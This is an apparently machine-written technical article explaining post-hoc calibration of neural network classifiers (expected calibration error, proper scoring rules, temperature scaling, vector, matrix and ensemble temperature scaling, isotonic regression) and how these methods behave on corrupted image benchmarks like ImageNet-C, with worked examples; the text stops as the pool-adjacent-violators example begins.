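# Temperature scaling and related post-hoc calibration methods, and how they perform on corrupted data

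## Calibration, how it is measured, and corrupted test data

A neural network classifier assigns a probability to each prediction, and in many networks that probability is systematically too high. Post-hoc calibration corrects this probability after training. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and fits a small function, the calibrator, on labelled examples that the network did not train on. The calibrator then converts the network's outputs into corrected probabilities. The best-known calibrator, temperature scaling, has one adjustable number, while isotonic regression and spline calibration fit a whole curve.

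The correction matters wherever people act on the probability as well as the label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network cannot confidently tell whether an obstacle is present. That policy fails if the network reports 0.95 in situations where it is right 85% of the time. But a calibrator is fitted on one set of images, and the car's camera will also produce blurred, noisy and foggy ones. Testing whether the correction still works on those images requires a measure of calibration and corrupted images with known labels.

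### Logits, confidence and calibration

For each input, a classifier with K classes computes K raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability (0.67 here) is its confidence. Doubling all three logits does not change the prediction but raises the confidence to 0.87. So the softmax alone does not guarantee that predictions made with 0.67 confidence are right two times in three.

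A model is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. As Guo and colleagues put it, out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions and doesn't require high accuracy. For example, a classifier that is right 55% of the time and always reports 0.55 is calibrated.

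This is calibration of the top prediction only. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) also describes two stricter versions. Suppose a model outputs 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for toad on each of ten images, and that seven of them show cats, one a dog and two toads. The top prediction is calibrated, since seven in ten are cats, but dogs appear at half the predicted rate and toads at twice the predicted rate. Class-wise calibration rules this out by requiring that, for each class, a share q of the inputs given probability q for that class belong to it. Calibration of the whole vector (also called full or multi-class calibration) is stricter still. It requires that, among all inputs given the same complete list of probabilities, the true labels occur in exactly those proportions. The class-wise version is weaker because errors on inputs with different vectors can cancel when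 the vectors share a probability for one class.

Which version of calibration an application needs depends on how much its decisions rely on the probabilities below the top one. For example, two outputs may both give 0.7 to "no creature on the road" but split the remaining 0.3 quite differently between a person and an animal. Experiments on corrupted images mostly measure calibration of the top prediction only, because it is far easier to estimate than calibration of the full probability vector. With a thousand classes, almost no two inputs have the same vector.

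### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Two predictions rarely have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. (Wang's 2023 survey, *Calibration in Deep Learning*, reverses these two labels.) The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so Guo and colleagues print a histogram of confidences above it.

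Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions and B_m is the set of predictions in bin m. Take 100 predictions that fall into two bins:

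| Predictions | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | +0.10 | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.08, but average confidence over all 100 predictions (0.81) exceeds overall accuracy (0.77) by only 0.04. This signed gap is smaller because the two bins err in opposite directions and their errors partly cancel, whereas the ECE uses absolute values. Lowering every confidence would improve calibration in the first bin and worsen it in the second.

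### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two older measures score each prediction against its own label, without bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. A prediction that gave the true class 0.7 scores 0.36, and one that gave it 0.1 scores 2.30. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability vector and the true label, written as a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For the output 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, it is 0.14 if the first class is true and 1.34 if the third is. Lower is better for both measures. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) divides the Brier score by the number of classes, so its values for a ten-class problem are a tenth of those given by the definition above.

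The Brier score and NLL are both proper scoring rules. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines a scoring rule as proper if no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true distribution of the labels, and as strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher one. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, an image has a true 0.7 chance of being a cat. Predicting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.42 and an expected NLL of 0.61, while predicting 0.9 raises them to 0.50 and 0.76.

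ECE can rate an uninformative model above an informative one. In Pavlovic's example, a model is given ten images, of seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and answers "cat, 0.7" every time. Its ECE is zero, although its output carries no information about any particular image. A model that gives 0.9 to the correct class of every image and 0.05 to each of the others is always right, but its ECE is 0.10 because its confidence is lower than its accuracy. The Brier score correctly favors the informative model, at 0.015 against 0.46 for the constant one (taking its full vector to be 0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Calibration alone is a poor goal because a model that always predicts the base rate really is calibrated, so even a measure without ECE's binning would have this problem.

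The expected value of any proper score is the sum of a calibration error and a remainder that depends on how well the model's outputs separate the classes, so a bad Brier score may reflect either. Applying a function to a network's outputs can't reduce the remainder, because it adds no information about the input. So if adding a calibrator to a fixed network lowers the Brier score, calibration must have improved. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, therefore ranks methods by this improvement and reports binned ECE only as a diagnostic. On corrupted images, NLL and the Brier score usually worsen simply because accuracy drops. Comparing the same network on the same images with and without its calibrator removes that effect.

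A single prediction that gives the true class a probability near zero can dominate the NLL, so the *CalArena* benchmark prefers the Brier score. However, Ovadia and colleagues note that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

### What binning does to ECE

The ECE of the worked example was 0.08 because its two groups were in separate bins. Putting them in one bin lowers the ECE to 0.04 with no change in the model. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes how overconfidence and underconfidence cancel inside a bin, which makes ECE too low. With unlimited data, this cancellation is the only distortion that binning introduces.

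Limited data, by contrast, bias the measured ECE upward, because chance moves the accuracy in a bin away from its true value and the absolute value in the formula counts a deviation in either direction as error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a model perfectly calibrated by construction, with confidences patterned on those of a 110-layer ResNet (a widely used convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With samples of 200 predictions and 15 bins, the measured ECE was substantial even though the true error was zero.

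This upward bias depends on accuracy, which matters especially for corrupted data. If a test set of 10,000 images is split evenly into 15 bins, each bin holds about 667. For a calibrated model, chance then produces an average gap of roughly 0.009 in a bin where accuracy is 0.9, and roughly 0.015 where it is 0.5. Corruption lowers accuracy, so a small part of any rise in ECE may be noise. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues encountered the problem in practice in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Within one family of networks, the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) analyses a squared version of ECE and finds that its statistical bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample size.

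The placement of the bins also matters. Networks tend to produce high confidences, so if the bins have equal width, the top one or two usually hold most of the predictions. Bins of equal mass, which each hold the same number of predictions, avoid this, and Roelofs and colleagues found them less biased. In a test of language models' verbalized confidence, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports differences of up to 0.037 between the two schemes. The main studies also use different bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 of equal width, Minderer and colleagues use 100 of equal mass, and Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, use 15 of equal mass. ECE values from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

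ECE is also biased in favour of certain calibrators. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin, so it almost directly reduces the gap that ECE measures. On CIFAR-10, Nixon and colleagues found that it cut ECE from 0.024 to 0.007, but the error measured separately for each class fell only from 0.030 to 0.021. Distortions like these can change which method a practitioner picks. Roelofs and colleagues used standard ECE to choose between histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling for ten networks, and the choice matched the one given by their best estimate of the true error in three cases. Choices made with their own variant, which uses as many equal-mass bins as possible while accuracy still rises from bin to bin, matched in seven.

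Other replacements avoid bins, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov error, which compares cumulative curves of confidence and accuracy. Binned ECE is still the usual metric, though. It is reasonable to trust it for large differences measured in the same way on the same data, and to check small differences with NLL or the Brier score as well.

### Why the networks of 2017 were overconfident

Much of the current interest in calibrators goes back to a comparison of two networks by Guo and colleagues on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had an average confidence close to its accuracy and an ECE of 0.049. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.165.

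They then varied the design and training of such networks. Adding layers or widening them raised ECE. Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside the network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had become less common, and using less of it also hurt calibration. As they increased weight decay, calibration kept improving well after accuracy had peaked.

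Guo and colleagues explain the miscalibration in terms of the training loss, which is the NLL. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the only way left to reduce the training NLL is to raise its confidence in those correct answers. On new images some answers are wrong, and the inflated confidence in them raises the test NLL. In one training run, the network began overfitting its probabilities late in training, and the test NLL worsened while the test error still improved from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that any of the design factors causes miscalibration.

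All of this describes the networks of 2017. By 2021 Minderer and colleagues found that several newer families, notably ones without convolutions, were more accurate and better calibrated. Hekler and colleagues found that the more recent image networks ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT are underconfident on clean photographs. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes overconfidence as the usual error, but it is no longer safe to assume that a network is overconfident, so a calibrator has to be able to raise or lower confidence.

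### Corrupted test sets, and other kinds of shift

In-domain test data come from the same distribution as the training and calibration data. To test methods on data from a different distribution, most researchers use the collections that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The largest, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of algorithmically generated corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each type comes in five severities, giving 75 corrupted versions of the set. Hendrycks and Dietterich also added one extra type for each group of related corruptions, so that researchers could tune their methods without using the main 15.

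| Group | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

CIFAR-10-C, from the same paper, corrupts the CIFAR-10 test images in this way, and CIFAR-100-C does the same for CIFAR-100. Later studies do not all use the same corruption types. Ovadia and colleagues test on 16 types and Hekler and colleagues on all 19, which is another reason to be careful when comparing averages from different papers.

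Corrupting an image does not change its label, so accuracy and ECE can be measured at every severity. A photograph of a frog is still labelled "frog" even when heavy noise makes the frog barely visible. As accuracy falls, confidence should fall with it. The severity numbers are settings of the corruption algorithm and do not put different corruptions on a common scale of difficulty. For example, fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does at the same severity. A corruption can be nearly invisible at severity 1 and extreme at severity 5, so an average over all five levels mixes very different conditions.

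Corruption shift uses altered copies of existing images, whereas natural shift uses new images. ImageNetV2 consists of 10,000 images collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The correct answer is still one of the model's classes, but these datasets have no adjustable severity and no clean version of each image for comparison.

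Fully out-of-distribution (OOD) data also fall outside the network's label set. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles might be given photographs of house numbers. None of its ten answers can be right, so its accuracy is zero and its ECE equals its average confidence. For such inputs, Ovadia and colleagues look only at how confident the predictions are and how widely they spread probability over the classes.

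## Temperature scaling and ensemble temperature scaling

Temperature scaling (TS) is the simplest widely used calibrator. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, and then applies the softmax as before:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Setting T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between the logits and makes the probabilities more even, while a lower one does the opposite. For the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51 at T = 2 and rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5. The probability of every class approaches 1/K as T approaches infinity, and the confidence approaches 1 as T approaches zero.

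Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order. The predicted class therefore stays the same for every input, so TS preserves accuracy.

Temperature scaling takes its name from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at temperature T is in each of its energy states. Guo and colleagues proposed the method for neural networks in 2017 and knew of no earlier use in calibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to 1958, when the statistician D. R. Cox used a single multiplier of this kind to test whether forecasts of yes-or-no events were calibrated.

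### Fitting the temperature

To fit T, a practitioner freezes the trained network, runs it once over the calibration set and stores the logits with the true labels. An optimiser then searches for the T that gives the lowest average NLL on these logits. For a new image, the only extra step is to divide the network's logits by T.

Fitting is fast because the network does not run again during the search. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of a standard optimiser, which took a fraction of a second. They held out 5,000 labelled images for the CIFAR networks and 25,000 for ImageNet, and they note that the held-out set can be the same one developers already use to tune training settings.

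TS can use the logarithms of a model's probabilities when the logits are unavailable. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for all classes, which the softmax cancels. TS therefore amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one.

### The condition at the optimum

The mathematics is easier with the inverse temperature β = 1/T. Write z_ik for the logit of class k on calibration image i, and y_i for that image's true class. The average NLL over n images is

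$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i y_i}\Bigr]$$

Differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives an average of the K logits, weighted by the scaled probabilities. The slope of the NLL is therefore

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}(\beta)\, z_{ik} - z_{i y_i}\Bigr]$$

At the best temperature, this slope is zero, so the average logit expected under the scaled probabilities equals the average logit of the true class. For an overconfident network at T = 1, the expected average is higher than the true-class average. The slope is then positive, so the fit lowers β, which raises T.

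Multiplying the logit condition by β gives an equivalent condition, that the average NLL equals the average entropy of the predictions. A prediction's entropy is the NLL it would have on average if its probabilities were correct. Guo and colleagues also derive TS by maximizing entropy. Among all the ways to assign probabilities to the calibration images while satisfying the logit condition, TS gives the highest total entropy, so it adds no confidence beyond what the condition requires.

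The second derivative of the NLL with respect to β = 1/T is the variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities, averaged over the images. A variance cannot be negative, so the NLL is convex in β and any local minimum is global. The NLL is not convex in T, because it levels off at log K as T grows, and a convex function that has started to rise cannot level off. But each T corresponds to exactly one β, so the NLL still has a single minimum in T, which bisection on the slope can find.

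If the network classifies every calibration image correctly, the NLL has no minimum at a finite, positive temperature. It keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit would make every prediction certain. This usually happens because the calibration set is too small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either requiring T to be at least 1 or slightly smoothing the labels. Smoothing seems the better default, because requiring T to be at least 1 also prevents TS from correcting an underconfident network. Mattei and Loureiro also state that a single misclassified image guarantees a unique minimum, but this is true only if the true class's logit is on average higher than the mean of all K logits. Any useful network should meet this condition. If it isn't met, the best temperature is infinite.

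Even a one-parameter fit can fail. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found a convergence fault in the code that Guo and colleagues had released. Over 1,365 experiments on tabular data, that code raised the average test NLL by 0.028, while a sound implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. The fault has since been fixed. Comparing the NLL on the calibration set before and after fitting would catch many such failures. A correct fit cannot raise it, because the optimiser can always choose T = 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

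### Worked examples

Take a two-class network that gives the predicted class a logit 4 higher than the other class on every image. Its confidence is always 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982. Suppose that it is right on 90% of the calibration images. With the two logits set to 4 and 0, the average logit of the true class is 0.90 × 4 = 3.6, but the network's probabilities imply 0.982 × 4 = 3.93. The two agree only when the scaled confidence is 0.90:

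$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4/T}} = 0.90 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{4}{T} = \ln 9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{4}{\ln 9} = 1.82$$

Dividing the logits by 1.82 reduces the gap from 4 to 2.20. The ECE falls from 0.082 to zero and the NLL from 0.42 to 0.33, but the network still misclassifies the same 10% of the images.

If the logit gap were 1 instead of 4, the confidence would be only 0.73 and the network would be underconfident. The same calculation gives T = 1/ln 9 = 0.46, which is below 1, so dividing by it widens the gap to 2.20. TS can therefore correct the underconfident networks of recent years as easily as the overconfident ones of 2017.

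Real networks produce many different logit gaps, but TS applies the same temperature to all of them. Raising T lowers the confidence on every image (unless all its logits are equal), so TS cannot both lower confidence where it is too high and raise it where it is too low. Mattei and Loureiro point out that, by a theorem from 1965, raising T also lowers the combined probability of the two most likely classes, of the three most likely, and so on.

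This matters for the 100 predictions used earlier to illustrate ECE, because the model was overconfident on 60 of them and underconfident on the other 40. Suppose the model chooses between two classes. The table compares three ways of choosing T.

| Rule for choosing T | T | Confidence where accuracy is 0.85 | Confidence where accuracy is 0.65 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 1 | 0.950 | 0.600 | 0.080 |
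| Lowest NLL (standard TS) | 1.64 | 0.858 | 0.562 | 0.040 |
| Average confidence equals accuracy | 1.34 | 0.900 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| Lowest ECE | 1.70 | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.036 |

Standard TS nearly fixes the calibration of the first group but makes the second even more underconfident. It favours the first group partly because that group is larger, but mainly because predictions with larger logit gaps have more weight in the condition that the optimal temperature satisfies. The gap is 2.94 in the first group and 0.41 in the second.

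*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2023) proposes the rule in the third row, which makes the average confidence on the calibration set equal to the accuracy. On eight image networks, standard TS gave temperatures between 1.07 and 2.14 and expectation consistency gave temperatures between 1.16 and 2.28, but their ECEs never differed by more than 0.005. In simulations where the true label probabilities did not follow a softmax curve, the two temperatures differed by up to about 30%, and expectation consistency had the lower ECE. It has the higher ECE in the table above, so neither rule is always better.

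Neither rule minimises ECE. For a DenseNet (a convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, Clarté and colleagues found that both rules gave temperatures far from the one with the lowest ECE. They do not recommend tuning T on ECE, because ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

TS preserves accuracy, but with three or more classes it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose one image has probabilities 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185, and another has 0.51, 0.4898 and 0.0002. At T = 2 their confidences become 0.48 and 0.50, so the second image now has the higher confidence. Anyone who sends the least confident predictions to a person for checking may therefore send different images after changing the temperature.

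### Overlapping classes and divided labels

Temperature scaling changes how sharply a network's probabilities concentrate on its top class, but it adds no information about which other classes are plausible. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) formalise this as a theorem about overlapping classes, where the same input could belong to either of two classes.

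The theorem concerns networks that have memorised their training labels. On each training image, the logit of the given label exceeds every other logit by more than the logarithm of the number of classes, and the logits change little near that image. Suppose there are 100 classes and an image is equally likely to be class A or class B. If the nearest training image is labelled A, the network gives A a high logit and may give B the same low logit as the other 98 classes. The best temperature then assigns 0.5 to A and about 0.005 to each other class, including B, whose true probability is 0.5.

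Chidambaram and Ge measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the amount by which the expected NLL exceeds that of the true probabilities. In this example it is 2.30, against 3.91 for assigning 1/100 to every class. TS does better than the uniform guess here, but both errors grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of classes. That is the sense in which the theorem says that TS becomes "no better than random". The result holds even if whoever fits T knows the true probabilities of every image. By contrast, they prove that, under further assumptions about the data, a variant of Mixup keeps the error below a constant. (Mixup trains the network on blends of images with correspondingly blended labels.)

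The theorem is about the whole probability vector. In the example, the top prediction has confidence 0.5 and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero.

The experiments in the same paper are weaker evidence than the theorem. In a two-class simulation with nearly complete overlap, Chidambaram and Ge report an average test NLL of 4.30 for ordinary training with TS and 0.82 for Mixup. An infinite temperature would give each class a probability of 0.5 and an NLL of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so a correctly fitted temperature could hardly have done much worse than that on test data from the same distribution. Their CIFAR-100 result without added label noise has the same problem, with an NLL of 5.50 against ln 100 ≈ 4.61 for uniform predictions. They modelled their code on that of Guo and colleagues, so the convergence fault described above may be the cause. The large advantage they report for Mixup probably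 reflects a failed fit as well as the limits of TS.

Label ambiguity appears to do little practical harm to temperature scaling on ordinary photographs. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) used CIFAR-10H, which contains about 51 people's judgments of each CIFAR-10 test image. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the human judgments, then scored both against the judgments. The second temperature was 26% to 32% higher, but it improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003. On sentence pairs whose relation people often disagree about, the improvement was 0.045 to 0.134. Those pairs come from collections built to expose disagreement, so a difference between calibration and test data may explain part of the larger improvement.

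Dogah attributes the gap to TS's assumption that every label is certain, but majority voting explains it more precisely. If each calibration image were labeled by one randomly chosen annotator, the expected NLL and the best temperature would be the same as with the full distribution of judgments. Majority labels hide the disagreement between annotators, so the fitted temperature is too low.

### Vector and matrix scaling

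Some methods address the limits of TS's single parameter by fitting more parameters. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K-by-K matrix and b adds a separate constant for each class. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of W, so each class has its own multiplier and constant. Both methods include TS as a special case and, like TS, are fitted by minimising NLL on the calibration set.

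Guo and colleagues compared all three on the 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100 whose overconfidence prompted much of this work:

| Calibrator | Fitted numbers | ECE | Test error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1653 | 27.83% | 1.50 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.0126 | 27.83% | 1.04 |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 0.0132 | 27.82% | 1.05 |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 0.2549 | 38.77% | 2.56 |

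TS removed over 90% of the measured calibration error. Vector scaling found nearly the same solution, since its 100 multipliers came out almost equal. Matrix scaling made calibration worse than no correction and raised the error rate by 11 percentage points. It fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images, so it largely overfit them. On CIFAR-10, where it has 110 parameters, its ECE for the corresponding network was 0.0100, close to the 0.0083 of TS. On ImageNet it has about a million parameters, and the fit did not converge.

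Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of networks is essentially low-dimensional, but Berta and colleagues argue that matrix scaling failed because it was fitted without regularization. Their argument starts from a simple two-class problem in which each class has a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. For a logistic regression classifier on such data, the ideal correction of a logit s has the form as² + bs + c. Temperature scaling has only the linear term, bs, so it omits the quadratic term, which arises when the variances differ, and the constant, which corrects a general bias toward one class.

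The paper's own method, structured matrix scaling, applies TS first and then fits a full matrix, penalizing every departure from the TS result. The penalties are stronger when there are few calibration examples or many classes, so the method falls back on TS when the data cannot support a more complex fit. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-110, it lowered the test NLL by 0.608, compared with 0.602 for TS, while matrix scaling without penalties raised it by 35. The difference was much larger on the small, older LeNet, where structured matrix scaling lowered the NLL by 0.273 and TS by 0.134. The low-dimensional view therefore holds fairly well for the deep network but poorly for LeNet.

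TS performs less well on tabular data, where most of the models were not deep networks. In the 1,365 experiments mentioned above, structured matrix scaling lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.0046, about twice as much as TS. Across the 65 datasets, structured matrix scaling had a statistically significantly better NLL rank than every other method, while TS did not differ significantly from no calibration.

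Matrix scaling can also change the predicted class, and penalties do not prevent this. Mattei and Loureiro prove that TS is the only correction of the form Wz + b that preserves the predicted class for all logits. The matrix may also add the same amount to all the logits of an image, but the softmax cancels that. A calibrator that is more flexible than TS and still guarantees the same predictions must therefore be nonlinear in the logits. One option is to vary the temperature from image to image, which a later section covers. Another is ensemble temperature scaling, which uses the same few fitted parameters for all images.

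### Ensemble temperature scaling

Zhang, Kailkhura and Han (2020), in *Mix-n-Match*, introduced ensemble temperature scaling (ETS) to make TS more flexible without changing predictions or requiring much more calibration data. It mixes three versions of the same prediction. If p is the network's original probability vector over K classes, the corrected probability of class k is

$$q_k = w_1\,\frac{p_k^{1/t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{1/t}} + w_2\,p_k + w_3\,\frac{1}{K}$$

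The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The first part is ordinary TS with temperature t, written in terms of probabilities, and it makes most of the correction. The second is the original prediction, which is TS with the temperature fixed at 1, and it keeps the result stable when the network is already well calibrated. The third gives every class the same probability, which is TS with the temperature fixed at infinity. Zhang and colleagues compare this third part to label smoothing, a training technique that replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower number and spreads the difference over the classes.

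The "ensemble" in ETS refers to the three corrections that it averages, all of which use the same set of logits from one network for each image. A deep ensemble instead averages the predictions of several separately trained networks and takes several times as much compute to train and run.

For example, suppose the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, with t = 2 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Because t = 2, the first part is the square root of each probability (0.949, 0.283 and 0.141) divided by the sum of the square roots, 1.373.

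| Part | Weight | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled with t = 2 | 0.6 | 0.691 | 0.206 | 0.103 |
| Original | 0.3 | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The first two parts of ETS preserve the order of the classes, and the third, the uniform part, adds the same amount to every class. ETS therefore keeps the original order, and so preserves accuracy, as long as the uniform part does not have all the weight.

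The uniform part also puts a ceiling on confidence. Even if the network is certain, the first two parts contribute at most w₁ + w₂ = 1 − w₃ to the predicted class, and the uniform part contributes w₃/K. The confidence can therefore never exceed

$$1 - w_3 + \frac{w_3}{K} = 1 - w_3\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)$$

With w₃ = 0.1, the highest confidence ETS can give is 0.933 for three classes and just over 0.900 for a thousand. ETS also gives every class a probability of at least w₃/K, so the NLL of a single prediction cannot exceed log(K/w₃). TS has neither limit, because at any finite temperature its confidence approaches 1 as the logit gap grows.

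A ceiling on confidence is useful if even the network's most confident predictions are sometimes wrong. If 5% of a dataset's labels are random errors, for example, accuracy levels off near 0.95 however large the logit gap becomes, and ETS can match this with a w₃ of about 0.05. A ceiling that is too low makes the network underconfident on images that it almost never gets wrong. The weight w₃ therefore has to be fitted to data, and the fit can reduce it to zero.

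ETS can lower some confidences while raising others, which TS cannot do. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, TS left an ECE of 0.040 because one group was overconfident and the other underconfident. ETS with t = 0.44, w₁ = 0.70, w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 0.30 brings the confidences to about 0.85 and 0.65, which match the two groups' accuracies. The temperature below 1 raises all the confidences, and the uniform component then lowers them, the highest ones most. Two adjustable numbers can often match two groups exactly, so this example shows only that ETS is more flexible. On real networks with many classes, Zhang and colleagues measured a lower calibration error for ETS than for TS.

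### Fitting the weights, and whether the problem is convex

ETS has three free parameters, since the third weight follows from the other two. Zhang and colleagues fit both TS and ETS by minimising squared error (the Brier score) instead of the NLL. The two losses give the same temperature in the example with a constant logit gap of 4, but they generally give different ones, mainly because the NLL penalises confident mistakes more heavily. In a two-class problem, a mislabelled calibration image with a logit gap of 20 adds about 20/T to the total NLL, but at most 2 to the total squared error. A few such images can noticeably raise a temperature fitted with the NLL.

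The joint search over the temperature and the weights is not a convex optimisation problem, although Zhang and colleagues call it one. It is convex only if t is held fixed, because the corrected probabilities are then linear in the weights, and both squared error and NLL are convex functions of those probabilities. In the example with a gap of 4 and an accuracy of 0.90, with all the weight on the first part, the average squared error is 0.181 at t = 2 and 0.362 at t = 10. If the function were convex in t, its value halfway between, at t = 6, would be at most the average of these, 0.271, but it is 0.294.

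Searching over 1/t makes the loss convex for ordinary TS, but not for ETS. With squared error, the loss in the same example rises after its minimum and then levels off as 1/t grows, which a convex function cannot do. NLL has the same problem when the uniform part has a fixed positive weight, because no class probability can fall below w₃/K, which limits the loss on a misclassified image.

The solution may also not be unique. If t = 1, the first two parts are identical and only the sum of their weights matters. If w₁ = 0, the temperature has no effect. Two runs can therefore return different parameters but the same calibrated probabilities, which is harmless. However, because the optimisation problem is not convex, a standard optimiser could also stop at a poor local minimum, which would be a problem.

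This is easy to guard against because there are only three free parameters. One option is to try a grid of temperatures and solve the convex problem for the weights at each. Another is to start from the fitted TS solution, with w₁ = 1 and the other weights at zero, and accept only steps that lower the loss. The result then fits the calibration set at least as well as TS under the chosen loss, though it may do worse on new images if the calibration set is small.

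## Isotonic regression and spline calibration

TS and ETS both apply a formula with one to three adjustable numbers. If the true relation between confidence and accuracy has a shape the formula cannot produce, even unlimited calibration data will not make the formula match it. Isotonic regression and spline calibration instead learn the shape from the data. Both take calibration predictions, each with a score and an outcome, and fit a curve that estimates the accuracy at every score. In the simplest use, the score is the network's confidence, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong.

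Isotonic regression and spline calibration both combine predictions with neighbouring scores, because a single outcome is very weak evidence of the accuracy at its score. Histogram binning also does this, but the user has to choose the bins. Isotonic regression derives the bins from the data by assuming that accuracy never falls as the score rises. Spline calibration uses no bins and assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with the score.

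### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

For n predictions with scores s_i and outcomes y_i, isotonic regression looks for the function g that minimises the squared error without ever decreasing:

$$\min_g \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(s_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(s_i)\le g(s_j)\ \text{whenever}\ s_i\le s_j$$

Zadrozny and Elkan first proposed isotonic regression for calibrating two-class models in 2002, according to *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023). The usual way to compute it, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV), dates from 1955.

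PAV sorts the predictions by score and treats each one as a block whose value is its outcome. Whenever a block has a higher value than the next block up, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block the average of its outcomes. It stops when the values no longer fall anywhere. Here is the result for six predictions:

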